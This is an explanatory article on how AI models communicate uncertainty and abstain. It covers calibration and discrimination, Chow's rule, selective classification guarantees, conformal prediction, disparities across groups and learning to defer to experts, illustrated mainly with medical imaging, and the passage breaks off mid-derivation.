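# Communicating AI uncertainty and abstention to the people and systems that use the output

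## What uncertainty signals are and who depends on them

AI models make mistakes, and the people and programs that use their output usually cannot look inside the model to find out which outputs are doubtful. They depend on uncertainty signals. An uncertainty signal is anything that indicates how likely an output is to be wrong. It may be a number, a hedge (a word or phrase, such as "may" or "suggests", that marks a claim as less than certain), a set of possible answers, or an abstention, in which the model withholds its answer. Machine-learning researchers call producing these signals uncertainty quantification. A downstream user is a person or system that acts on a model's output without access to the model's internals, such as a doctor reading an automated finding or the hospital program that decides which scan the doctor opens next.

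In this invented example, an uncertainty signal helps a doctor find a model's errors. The model reads 1,000 scans and reports a finding for each, along with a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how likely an output is to be correct. It scores 600 findings at 0.98 and gets 12 of them wrong. It scores the other 400 at 0.80 and gets 80 wrong. A doctor who sees only the findings faces a 9.2% error rate on every report. A doctor who also sees the scores can separate reports that are wrong 2% of the time from reports that are wrong 20% of the time. If the doctor has time to re-read 400 scans, the low-scoring ones include 80 of the 92 errors, while 400 chosen at random would include about 37, even though the model's accuracy is the same in both cases.

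### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) illustrate this with a calibrated model that gives a group of retina images an 80% chance of disease, and eight in ten of them show disease. The scores in the example are calibrated, since the model is right on 588 of the 600 scans (98%) and on 320 of the 400 (80%).

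Discrimination is how well a confidence score ranks correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random ranking gives 0.5. The example has an AUROC of 0.76, with ties counted as half.

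A score can have either property without the other. Keep the same 1,000 findings, errors included, and change only the numbers attached to them:

| Scores on the same 1,000 findings | Average gap between score and accuracy | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on 600, 0.80 on 400 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.076 |
| 0.908 on all 1,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.084 |
| 0.99 on 600, 0.95 on 400 | 0.066 | 0.76 | 0.085 |

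The constant score of 0.908 is perfectly calibrated, because the model is right 908 times in 1,000, but it is useless for deciding which scans to re-read. The inflated scores in the bottom row rank the scans in the same order as the originals, but a doctor who trusted a score of 0.95 would expect 20 errors among 400 scans and get 80.

The last column holds the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the result (1 for a correct finding, 0 for a wrong one), where lower is better. It equals reliability error minus resolution plus a base term. Reliability error is the squared gap between score and accuracy. Resolution measures how far the accuracy of the differently scored groups spreads around the overall accuracy. The base term depends only on overall accuracy and is 0.908 × 0.092 = 0.0835 here. The sum is 0 − 0.0078 + 0.0835 for the original scores and 0.0091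 − 0.0078 + 0.0835 for the inflated ones. The inflated scores are therefore slightly worse than the useless constant, although they would lead the doctor to the same 80 errors as the originals, which shows that a single summary number can hide the property a particular recipient needs.

Miscalibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, note that a mapping which preserves the order of the scores can correct miscalibration after the fact. Such a mapping cannot improve discrimination, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, makes the same point about models that abstain.

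Real systems show both patterns. Alves and Vermeersch had a small language model answer questions, nearly all from one reading-comprehension dataset, and compared several ways of scoring the answers. The model's stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.07, compared with 0.22 for a simple classifier that read the model's internal state. But the classifier had higher resolution (0.064 against 0.012), and the stated confidence took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, which leaves few places to put a cut-off. The size of the resolution gap may be specific to that model, but *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Three signals had nearly equal calibration error, though the one based on behavioral consensus had more than double the resolution of the model's stated confidence.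 *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), a study of groups of deliberating models, reports the reverse case, in which higher confidence usually indicated the better answer but overstated how often it was right.

Weak discrimination makes a model's confidence less useful for deciding when to hand a question to a person. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recalibrated a model's confidence and used it to choose which questions people should answer instead. Accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.3%. The gain was small partly because people were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and partly because the model's confidence was too similar on its right and wrong answers for the routing to find those questions.

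Some deployed scores are meant only to rank cases. The mammography software in *Personalized breast cancer screening with selective addition of digital breast tomosynthesis* scores each exam from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of exams at each score and more than 85% of cancers at 10. Far fewer than one in ten screened women have cancer, so most exams scored 10 are from women without it, and a 10 does not mean that cancer is nearly certain. The score also measures risk of disease rather than confidence that a diagnosis is correct, and the two are easy to confuse. If a classifier puts the chance of disease at 30% and reports "no disease", its confidence in that report is 70%.

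### Two sources of doubt

A score of 0.80 doesn't show why the model is uncertain. Some of the 400 scans may be blurred because the patient moved, and even a skilled reader would be unsure about them. Others may be sharp but show a rare disease or come from a make of scanner missing from the training data, and a specialist might read these easily. Researchers call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from an ambiguous or noisy input, and epistemic when it comes from gaps in what the model has learned. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that the words mean "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge".

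Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, give an example of uncertainty in the model itself. They drew 1,000 random resamples of a heart-disease dataset, trained a simple model on each, and compared the risk estimates for two patients. The patients' average risks were similar, at 55% and 65%, but the estimates had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. The second patient's result therefore depended much more on who happened to be in the training data. Kompa and colleagues would flag that patient as needing more information before a clinical decision.

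The two sources of doubt call for different responses. A new scan may fix a blurred image, while a second reader of the same image will probably be stuck too. For the rare disease, a second reader may help but a new scan probably won't. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that most clinical systems merge both sources into one confidence score. It adds that heatmaps built on such scores are meant to show physicians where an image needs care, but often mark gaps in the training data instead, and that clinicians then mistake these gaps for a medically difficult case.

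Separating the two kinds of uncertainty is harder than their definitions suggest. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, imagine a model that has narrowed its hypotheses to two, that an event is certain to happen or that it is certain not to. The model's epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if the term means disagreement among the remaining hypotheses, but close to its minimum if it means the number of hypotheses left. Both definitions have serious defenders. Kirchhof and colleagues also cite experiments in which estimates of the two kinds rose and fell almost together, with rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, find that widely used methods overstate the uncertainty due to data and understate the uncertainty due to the model. This is more dangerous than the reverse error because it makes ignorance look like an unavoidable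 feature of the case.

Conversation blurs the line further. The question of when the first Harry Potter film came out has no single answer unless the country is specified. As a fixed input, the question is irreducibly ambiguous, but a chatbot can resolve the ambiguity by asking which country is meant. Kirchhof and colleagues take up an older view from engineering, that the labels mark which doubts someone intends to reduce. This seems the most useful reading for a downstream user, who needs to know whether a better input or a better-informed reader would help.

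### Three kinds of recipient

The professional at the screen has the most information for judging the output. A radiologist can see the scan, whatever the interface displays, and often the patient's history, some of which the model may never have received. The radiologist cannot see the training data or whether today's scan resembles it. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists in Thailand, each with four years' experience of chest X-ray software. One named heatmaps and confidence levels as the most useful things on the display, and also described learning what the software often gets wrong and checking those findings again. Daily use had given these doctors their own rough estimate of the software's error rate, which other recipients have no chance to form.

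A person who receives the claim second-hand, such as a patient or a referring physician, gets it in somebody else's words, usually without the score, and may not be told that a model was involved. *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026) reports that 12 of 51 prostate cancer patients surveyed in Belgium did not know whether AI had played a part in their diagnosis. Physicians in the same study disagreed about telling patients, and one radiologist feared that mentioning AI would make the report less clear. In *Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, 196 of 223 respondents wanted disclosure of AI involvement, and of any discrepancy between the AI's reading and the doctor's, as standard care. *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* notes that health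 systems have no template for such disclosure.

A program that uses the output receives only the fields another program sends it. It has no scan to check and no record of past mistakes unless someone builds one in. A clearance summary from the US medical-device regulator, the FDA (2025), describes chest X-ray software that looks for urgent findings and notifies the hospital's worklist system, which moves the scan up the queue. The software sends a notification when its internal score passes a cut-off. For a collapsed lung, a cut-off of 0.20 catches 97.1% of cases and wrongly flags 11.8% of scans without one; a cut-off of 0.40 catches 90.7% and wrongly flags 3.3%. The worklist receives the notification without the score, so it can't distinguish a scan that barely passed from one that passed easily. A summary that Innolitics reproduces lists "flag" or "(blank)" as the entire output of a similar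 product, BraveCX.

These recipients need different things. A program can compare a number with a threshold but can do little with a paragraph of caveats, so Kirchhof and colleagues favor numbers for automated recipients. For people, they favor text that sets out the competing possibilities and the reasons for doubt, partly because users may trust a high number blindly. One system often has to serve both. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes MASAI, a randomized trial of AI in breast screening in which the software assigned exams to one reader or two according to risk and also supported the radiologists who read them.

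### From estimate to action

The signal passes through five stages between the model and the decision. For one of the 400 doubtful scans, the system estimates its confidence at 0.80. It then expresses the estimate as a number, a color, or a word such as "probable". Software or people pass the signal to the next recipient, who interprets it and then acts, perhaps by signing the report or ordering another scan.

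The estimate itself can be wrong. Rudner and Toner warn that the raw scores a classifier assigns to its possible answers are generally poor guides to its uncertainty. Training rewards correct outputs more than accurate probabilities, and the scores must add up to one even when none of the answers fits. A classifier that reads handwritten zip codes must still divide its confidence among ten digits when the image shows a squashed insect. Later stages can also make a good estimate useless. The word "probable" may cover both 0.98 and 0.80, the receiving program may have no field for a score, a doctor may mistake 0.80 for the chance of disease, and a clinic that understands the scores may have nobody free to re-read 400 scans. Once any stage has merged the two groups, everyone after it faces a 9.2% error rate again unless they can examine the scan themselves.

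Abstention is an uncertainty signal that is hard to overlook. If the hospital lets the model answer only above 0.90, it answers 600 scans and withholds 400 findings. This is selective prediction, with a coverage (the share of cases answered) of 60% and a selective risk (the error rate among those answered) of 2%. When the withheld cases go to a named alternative, usually a human expert, the abstention is a deferral. Rabanser also mentions a more powerful model and further data collection as alternatives.

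### The case for models that can say "I don't know"

In 2021, Kompa and colleagues argued that medical models should be able to abstain, much as a physician who meets an unusual case asks a colleague. Four of the most widely cited medical machine-learning models since 2016 had no mechanism for abstaining and reported no measures such as calibration. Kompa and colleagues compared this to a hurricane forecast that gives the most likely point of landfall but leaves out the "cone of uncertainty" around it, which officials need to plan evacuations.

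They expected doctors using a model that predicts sepsis to attend at once to patients with confident predictions and order more laboratory tests for the others. A model that locates organs should report high uncertainty for a patient whose organs are mirrored left to right. A hospital whose measurements differ from those in the training data should see more abstentions, and so learn that something has changed. They did not want abstention to hide the model's output, which could stay on the screen with an automatic request for a human to look again. In the scan example, the doctor would see 400 provisional findings, each marked as needing a second look.

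This was an argument with an illustrative calculation. It included no trial of doctors working with an abstaining model, so its claim that such models would earn physicians' trust was a prediction. The weakest part is the hope that uncertainty will rise when conditions change. Rudner and Toner stress that a model is not guaranteed to stay calibrated on data meaningfully different from its training data, and that nobody can verify in advance how it will estimate its chances of being right in untested conditions. An abstention would be most valuable in an unfamiliar hospital, but the model is also most likely to be confidently wrong there. Kompa and colleagues acknowledged that estimating uncertainty remained an open problem, but still wanted it to become a required part of clinical use.

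Practice has changed slowly since then. *Artificial Intelligence and the Expanding Universe of Cardio-Oncology*, a review of AI for the heart damage that cancer treatment can cause, finds that very few published models report uncertainty or define when a doctor should not trust them. *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision* finds that most systems in its field give a label or a probability without indicating how reliable it is. In interviews that Koshmanova and colleagues conducted in late 2025, one radiologist said that such software "will never say that it doesn't know".

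## How a classifier decides when to abstain

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "disease" and "no disease". It does this for every case, however doubtful, unless its designers add a rule for abstaining. The usual rule compares a confidence score with a threshold. Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in 1957, derives the threshold from how undesirable each possible outcome is.

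Suppose a correct answer costs nothing, an error costs 1 and an abstention costs c. Let p be the probability of the most likely class. An answer naming that class is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is 1 − p. Any other class is less probable and would cost more. Abstaining costs c whatever the truth turns out to be. Answering is therefore at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ c, which rearranges to

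p ≥ 1 − c.

Under Chow's rule, a classifier abstains when the expected harm from giving its most likely answer is greater than the harm from abstaining. With two classes, the more likely class has a probability of at least 0.5, so the expected harm from answering is at most half the harm from an error. A hospital that considers an abstention more than half as bad as an error therefore has no reason to let the classifier abstain.

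In the earlier example of 1,000 scans, the model made 12 errors among the 600 findings scored 0.98 and 80 among the 400 scored 0.80. If ten abstentions count as much as one error, c is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.90. The model answers 600 scans and withholds 400, for a total loss of 12 + 40 = 52, compared with 92 for answering everything. If the clinic is short of readers and c is 0.25, the threshold drops to 0.75. The model then answers all 1,000 scans, for a total loss of 92, because withholding the 400 would raise it to 112.

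The rule works only if the scores are calibrated, because it compares p with a fixed number. With the inflated scores of 0.99 and 0.95, the classifier never abstains at a threshold of 0.90, and the cost goes back up to 92. Someone who checked the scores against known results could raise the threshold to 0.97 and restore the original split.

Errors are rarely all equally harmful. Let q be the probability of disease, and suppose that a missed disease has a loss of 10, a false alarm 1 and an abstention 0.2. The answer "no disease" then has an expected loss of 10q, and "disease" has an expected loss of 1 − q. Both exceed 0.2 when q is between 0.02 and 0.80, so the model should abstain in that range. It should withhold "no disease" when it is 95% sure, but it may report "disease" when it is 85% sure. Casacuberta and Kanade (2025) prove in *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* that the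 cases where abstaining has the lowest expected loss always form one unbroken range of probabilities. They also show that a single predictor can serve many sets of losses without retraining, provided it is calibrated within a large collection of subgroups as well as overall.

### Coverage and selective risk

People often can't put a price on an abstention. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that disengages and alerts the driver, and ask what cost anyone would assign to that. They start from a tolerable error rate instead. Let f(x) be the model's answer for case x, and let g(x) be 1 if the model answers and 0 if it abstains. Let the loss be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then

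coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss × g(x)] / coverage,

where E is the average over all cases. For the scans with a threshold of 0.90, the formulas give the 60% coverage already mentioned and a selective risk of 0.012/0.60 = 2%.

Moving the threshold traces a risk-coverage curve. The example has only two distinct scores, so a hospital that wants 80% coverage must accept 200 of the 400 tied scans at random. It can expect 52 errors (12 + 40) among 800 answers, a selective risk of 6.5%.

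*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) compares such curves with the best any ranking could achieve. A perfect ranking would place every correct answer above every wrong one. For a model with overall accuracy a, selective risk would then be zero up to a coverage of a, and 1 − a/coverage beyond that. For the scans, a perfect ranking would allow 90.8% coverage with no errors, but ranking by the actual scores gives 12 errors at 60% coverage.

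The curve does not show what happens to the withheld cases. Konuk, Welch and colleagues point out in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* that abstaining on everything usually appears to be the best policy when selective risk is the only measure. The sensible threshold depends on who takes over the withheld cases and how often that person is right.

### Where the score comes from

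The simplest confidence score is the highest softmax probability. A neural network produces a raw score for each class, and the softmax function takes the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, giving positive numbers that add up to one. Raw scores of 3, 1 and 0 become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence score is 0.84. This requires no extra computation. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv found that this score gave about 10% error at 60% coverage. Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the same network many times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answer varies, gave more than 20% error at the same coverage.

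An ensemble combines several networks that a developer has trained separately from different random starting points. It averages their probabilities for each class and uses the largest average as its confidence score. If three networks give "disease" 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40, the ensemble's confidence is 0.75, although a hospital with only one of them might have seen 0.95. Ten networks take ten times as much computation to train and run as one.

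Both methods add abstention to networks trained to answer everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, train the two abilities together, on the reasoning that a student who must answer any five of ten exam questions does better by studying only the five easiest topics. Their network has a shared body and three outputs, or heads. The prediction head names a class, and the selection head produces a number between 0 and 1 that decides whether to answer. An auxiliary head, which the developer discards after training, has to classify every case. Training minimizes

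½ × [selective risk + 32 × (coverage shortfall)²] + ½ × (auxiliary head's loss),

where the shortfall is how far coverage falls below a chosen target. If the target is 80% and the network answers only 70%, the penalty is 32 × 0.01 = 0.32. Without the auxiliary head, the network would settle on an easy part of the training data before it had learned generally useful features.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, SelectiveNet had an error rate of 0.86% at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for the softmax score. But the developer must train a separate network for each coverage target, and the network can still miss its target. One trained for 75% coverage answered 80.2% of new images. The softmax score missed by more, answering 64.2% when its threshold was set on the training images. Geifman and El-Yaniv correct the coverage by resetting the threshold on fresh images,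 which need no labels because coverage is just the share of images that pass the threshold. Rabanser leaves SelectiveNet out of the classification comparisons described below because earlier studies had found a later training method better throughout.

A network's training history can also provide a score for deciding when to abstain. Developers commonly save copies of a network, called checkpoints, during training. In *Selective Classification Via Neural Network Training Dynamics*, Rabanser, Thudi and colleagues (2022) proposed running a new case through these checkpoints and abstaining if late ones disagree with the final one. Rabanser develops the method in a 2025 thesis. With T checkpoints, the score is the sum of (t/T)^k over every checkpoint t whose label differs from the final label, so later disagreements count for more. Values of k from 1 to 3 worked best.

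Suppose there are five checkpoints and k is 1. If only the first disagrees with the final label, the score is 1/5 = 0.2. If the third and fourth disagree, the score is 3/5 + 4/5 = 1.4, and the model abstains on this case first. The method assumes that a network settles early on easy cases and keeps changing its answer on hard ones. In a synthetic test with two overlapping clusters of points, the checkpoints disagreed over large areas where the clusters were almost indistinguishable but the softmax score stayed high.

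Rabanser compared the scores on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, using networks with the same accuracy at full coverage. The figures below are selective risks in percent. The last row is calculated from the formula for a perfect ranking at the same accuracy.

| Score | 100% coverage | 90% | 80% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 24.9 | 21.8 | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 24.9 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 5.2 |
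| Checkpoints of one network | 24.9 | 19.6 | 15.4 | 5.4 |
| Ensemble and checkpoints combined | 24.9 | 18.9 | 15.0 | 5.1 |
| Perfect ranking | 24.9 | 16.6 | 6.1 | 0 |

Checkpoints saved during a single training run match the ensemble, though every new case has to pass through many saved copies. About ten are enough if the model abstains on no more than 30% to 50% of cases, and 25 to 50 are needed if it abstains more often. The method also suits sensitive records that are protected by differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much a trained model can reveal about any one person's data. Each further training run on the same data counts as a further leak, so an ensemble uses up more of the permitted leakage, while reusing checkpoints adds none. Only someone who holds the saved copies can compute this score, so most downstream users cannot.

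All four scores remain far from the perfect ranking at 80% coverage. Part of this gap can't be closed because some images are ambiguous. Rabanser and Papernot attribute the rest to a model too weak for the task, a poor ranking of its answers, too few cases for measuring performance, imperfect training, and a change in the data. They tried several remedies on CIFAR-100 with three sizes of network. Temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant, clearly improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. With more than two classes, it can reorder a few cases, so it has a small effect on the gap. Ensembles narrowed the gap most. Sorting the scores into a few bins, another common way to calibrate, can make abstention worse because it creates ties.

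A useful check is to train a second model to predict the first one's mistakes. If the second model identifies those mistakes better than the first model's confidence does, the ranking of predictions by confidence can still improve.

The choice of method may matter less in a clinic than these benchmarks suggest. Konuk and colleagues trained seven types of model to classify ovarian tumors, using ultrasound images of 3,652 patients from 20 centers. On patients from the same centers, the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels was 0.079 for an ordinary network and 0.068 for an ensemble. The test included only 278 patients, so this difference could be due to chance. No method was best on every measure.

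### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

A selective risk of 2% measured on past cases is only an estimate of the risk on future ones. Geifman and El-Yaniv give a method for turning that estimate into a guarantee. The hospital takes a finished model and a calibration set of cases with known answers that were not used in training. It chooses a threshold, counts the errors among the cases the model answers, and calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be.

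Suppose the hospital fixes its threshold in advance, the model answers 200 calibration cases, and 4 of the answers are wrong. The 95% upper bound is the error rate b at which four or fewer errors would turn up only 5% of the time:

Σ (j = 0 to 4) C(200, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(200 − j) = 0.05.

Each term is the probability of exactly j errors, and C(200, j) counts the ways of choosing which j answers are wrong. The solution is b ≈ 0.045. The hospital saw an error rate of 2% but can promise only that the true rate is at most 4.5%. More data at the same error rate would lower the bound, and 12 errors in 600 answers would give 3.2%. Even with no errors in 200 answers, the bound would be 1.5%, so the hospital can never promise a rate of at most 1% from a calibration set of that size.

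The hospital usually wants the threshold that gives the most coverage within its target risk. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best could push the chance that the bound is wrong above 5%, since one threshold may look good by luck. The algorithm therefore sorts the calibration cases by confidence and repeatedly halves the range of possible thresholds. If the bound meets the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. A calibration set of 400 cases needs nine such steps, and each step may use only a ninth of the permitted 5%. This raises the bound for 4 errors in 200 answers from 4.5% to 6.1%.

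Geifman and El-Yaniv tested this with a much stricter failure probability of 0.1%. For a target risk of 1% on CIFAR-10, the model answered 78.6% of held-out images and got 0.92% of them wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, it answered only 21% for a 2% target. Measured risk stayed below the bound in every test they report. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) restates the theorem for models that label data automatically.

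The guarantee doesn't require calibrated scores or even a good ranking, since a poor score lowers coverage but doesn't invalidate the guarantee. It assumes that the calibration cases are independent draws from the same population as future cases, and that the model stays the same. It can also fail if the calibration set is unrepresentative by chance. If 100 hospitals each drew their own set and used the 95% version, up to five could be expected to have a true risk above their bound. The guarantee applies to the average risk over all answered cases, so errors could still be more frequent for some patients than for others.

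### Returning a set of labels

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels instead of a single answer or an abstention. The developer chooses how often the set should contain the true label, and the method adjusts the size of the sets to achieve that rate.

Suppose a hospital wants the true label in the set at least 80% of the time and has nine calibration scans. For each one it computes a nonconformity score, which here is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true label. A high score means the truth looked unlikely to the model. Sorted, the nine scores are

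0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85.

With n calibration cases and a target of 80%, the cut-off is the score at position (n + 1) × 0.80, rounded up. Here that is position 8, where the score is 0.60. The set for a new scan includes every label with a nonconformity score of at most 0.60, which means the model gave that label a probability of at least 0.40.

| New scan | Pneumonia | Fluid | Clear | Set returned |
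|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | pneumonia |
| B | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | pneumonia, fluid |
| C | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.30 | none |

This works because, if the new scan comes from the same population as the nine, its score for the true label is equally likely to fall in any of the ten positions when all ten scores are sorted together. It lands in one of the lowest eight with probability 8/10, and in those cases the true label is in the set. This holds regardless of the model's quality, although a poor model produces larger, less useful sets.

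Rabanser notes that a system can treat an empty set of labels, or a set above some size limit, as an abstention. When there are only two classes, Casacuberta and Kanade treat abstaining as returning both labels. Finding out whether people decide better with such sets requires separate experiments with human readers.

"Coverage" can mean the share of cases a model answers, but papers on conformal prediction also use it for the rate at which prediction sets contain the true label. The guaranteed rate is an average over cases and over possible calibration sets. Suppose a method guarantees 90%, and 1,000 patients include 800 with common conditions and 200 with a rare one. The sets could contain the true label for 780 of the common cases and only 120 of the rare ones. That is 900 of 1,000, which meets the guarantee, but a patient with the rare condition has a 40% chance that the set leaves it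 out. A 90% guarantee also doesn't mean that a set with only one label has a 90% chance of being right.

A developer can calibrate separately for each group if the groups are known in advance and each has enough cases. For problems with two classes, Casacuberta and Kanade extend the guarantee to overlapping groups, such as women, patients over 70, and women over 70. That still isn't a guarantee for an individual patient, who belongs to many groups at once and may be unusual in a way that nobody listed.

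### Data unlike the training data

Every guarantee above depends on future cases resembling the calibration cases. To test what happens when they don't, Rabanser and Papernot used photographs with increasingly severe artificial corruption and cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. Selective accuracy fell further below that of a perfect ranking as the corruption worsened, and it also fell at the new hospital. The models made more confident errors, which a threshold lets through.

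In the ultrasound study by Konuk and colleagues, average selective risk rose at unseen hospitals from 0.079 to 0.092 for the ordinary network and from 0.068 to 0.079 for the ensemble. The best combined results at those hospitals came from sending more cases to doctors, which partly supports the hope of Kompa and colleagues that a model would abstain more in unfamiliar conditions. But a hospital would have to know the right threshold beforehand, and Konuk and colleagues warn that one chosen on the original data may not work elsewhere. They recommend collecting new data at each site.

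A rise in errors can be hard to notice. A hospital can measure coverage every day by counting abstentions, but it needs the true diagnoses to measure selective risk, the error rate among answered cases. If a new scanner raised selective risk from 2% to 10% while the model still answered 60% of scans, the coverage figure would not change. Resetting the threshold on unlabeled local scans would set coverage to the intended level but leave the higher error rate in place.

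### Groups with different error rates

Abstention can also fail part of a familiar population. The table shows an invented model that answers only its more confident cases:

| Patients | Errors if it answers everyone | Errors among cases it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in group A | 50 of 900 (5.6%) | 10 of 710 (1.4%) |
| 100 in group B | 55 of 100 (55%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| All 1,000 | 105 of 1,000 (10.5%) | 40 of 760 (5.3%) |

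Abstention halves the overall error rate, but a hospital that looked only at the bottom row would miss that it makes the answers for group B worse. In that group, the model was right on about half of the doubtful cases it withheld, and most of the confident answers it kept are wrong.

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in five real datasets where models were known to rely on misleading cues. In one, the task was to detect fluid around the lung in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for tubes and other devices and miss the fluid in patients without them. Detecting it matters most in those patients, since they may still be undiagnosed and untreated.

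Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group didn't reliably rise. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where the task was to identify hair color and the misleading cue was gender, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the X-rays and two other datasets, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%. Every group's accuracy rose on that dataset, but the gap between those two groups grew from 12 points to 20.

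Jones and colleagues explain this using the margin, the model's confidence on a case, counted as negative when the answer is wrong. Abstention removes the cases with margins closest to zero. If a group's margins follow a normal curve, or another symmetric distribution that meets a technical condition, raising the confidence threshold for answering steadily improves accuracy on the cases still answered for a group that starts above 50% and steadily worsens it for one that starts below. The worst group in the celebrity photographs started below 50%. The result doesn't explain the mixed pattern on the X-rays, where the worst group started above 50% but had a long tail of confident errors.

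A group that starts above 50% accuracy can still fall behind. Jones and colleagues compared real models with a hypothetical benchmark that gives the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but spreads them without regard to group. The real models served the worst group less well. The researchers also derived a condition for a model to match or beat this benchmark at every threshold. If the worst group's error rate is 30% and everyone else's is 5%, borderline cases must be at least 30/5 = 6 times as common within the worst group as among the others. Few models are likely to meet this condition, and it gets harder to meet as the original gap grows.

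It seems better to close the accuracy gap between groups before adding abstention. Jones and colleagues retrained their models with group distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the loss of the worst-performing group. Accuracy across groups became much more similar when the models answered every case. Abstention then consistently improved the worst group's accuracy on every dataset, though it fell slightly short of the benchmark on two. The training needs a group label for each case, which many hospitals don't have, and it helps only the groups that someone chose to record.

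Casacuberta and Kanade give an algorithm for deciding when to abstain. It keeps answers accurate and limits how often the model abstains within each listed group, compared with the best abstaining rule from a chosen family. Without this limit, a model could keep its errors low for a group by rarely answering. In medicine, patients in that group would avoid the model's mistakes but wait longer for a reading whenever doctors were in short supply. The work is mainly theoretical, with tests on synthetic data.

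## How a model learns which cases to defer to a person

A confidence threshold does not account for who will handle the withheld cases. The doctor on duty may read some of them very well and others no better than the model would. Learning to defer trains a model to compare its own chance of being right with an expert's. The developer needs past cases with both the true answer and the expert's answer.

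Let h(x) be the model's answer for case x, m the expert's answer and y the truth. Let r(x) be 1 if the model defers and 0 if it answers. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, look for the h and r that minimize

E[(1 − r(x)) × 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) × 1{m ≠ y}],

where 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The first term counts the model's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the expert's errors on the cases it hands over.

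The best decision for a single case follows directly. As before, let p be the probability of the most likely class, so that answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. If e is the probability that the expert is right, deferring has an expected loss of 1 − e, and the model should defer when

e ≥ p.

If asking the expert also carries a penalty c, the condition becomes e − c ≥ p. Chow's rule is the special case in which the expected loss from handing a case over is always the same.

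These four invented scans show how the rule differs from a threshold on the model's own confidence:

| Scan | Model's top class probability (p) | Expert's chance of being right (e) | Threshold of 0.80 | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.99 | answers | defers |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | abstains | defers |
| C | 0.60 | 0.55 | abstains | answers |
| D | 0.90 | 0.75 | answers | answers |

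Under the deferral rule, the model defers on scan A even though it is 95% sure, and answers scan C even though it has a 40% chance of being wrong. A doctor could therefore wrongly assume that A is a hard case, and a patient could wrongly assume that the model is confident about C. A deferral means only that the expert is more likely than the model to be right, so the recipient needs to see p and e to know how doubtful the case is. The rule also doesn't help with scans like C, on which both the model and the expert do poorly, unless the hospital adds a third option, such as another test.

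### Adding a "defer" class

Developers can't easily train a network on the objective above because it counts errors. A small change to the network usually leaves the count the same, so the count doesn't show which way to adjust the network. Developers instead minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth substitute that should lead to the same decisions.

Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more class. The network has an output for each ordinary class and one for deferral, and a softmax makes them all add up to one. If q_y is the output for the true class and q_d the output for "defer", the loss on one training case is

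−log q_y − 1{m = y} × log q_d.

The first term is the usual classifier loss, which falls as q_y rises. The second term falls as q_d rises, but only when the expert was right. In use, the model defers if q_d is at least as large as every class output.

Suppose a case has class probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the expert is right 80% of the time on cases like it. The average loss over many such cases is

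−0.7 log q_1 − 0.3 log q_2 − 0.8 log q_d.

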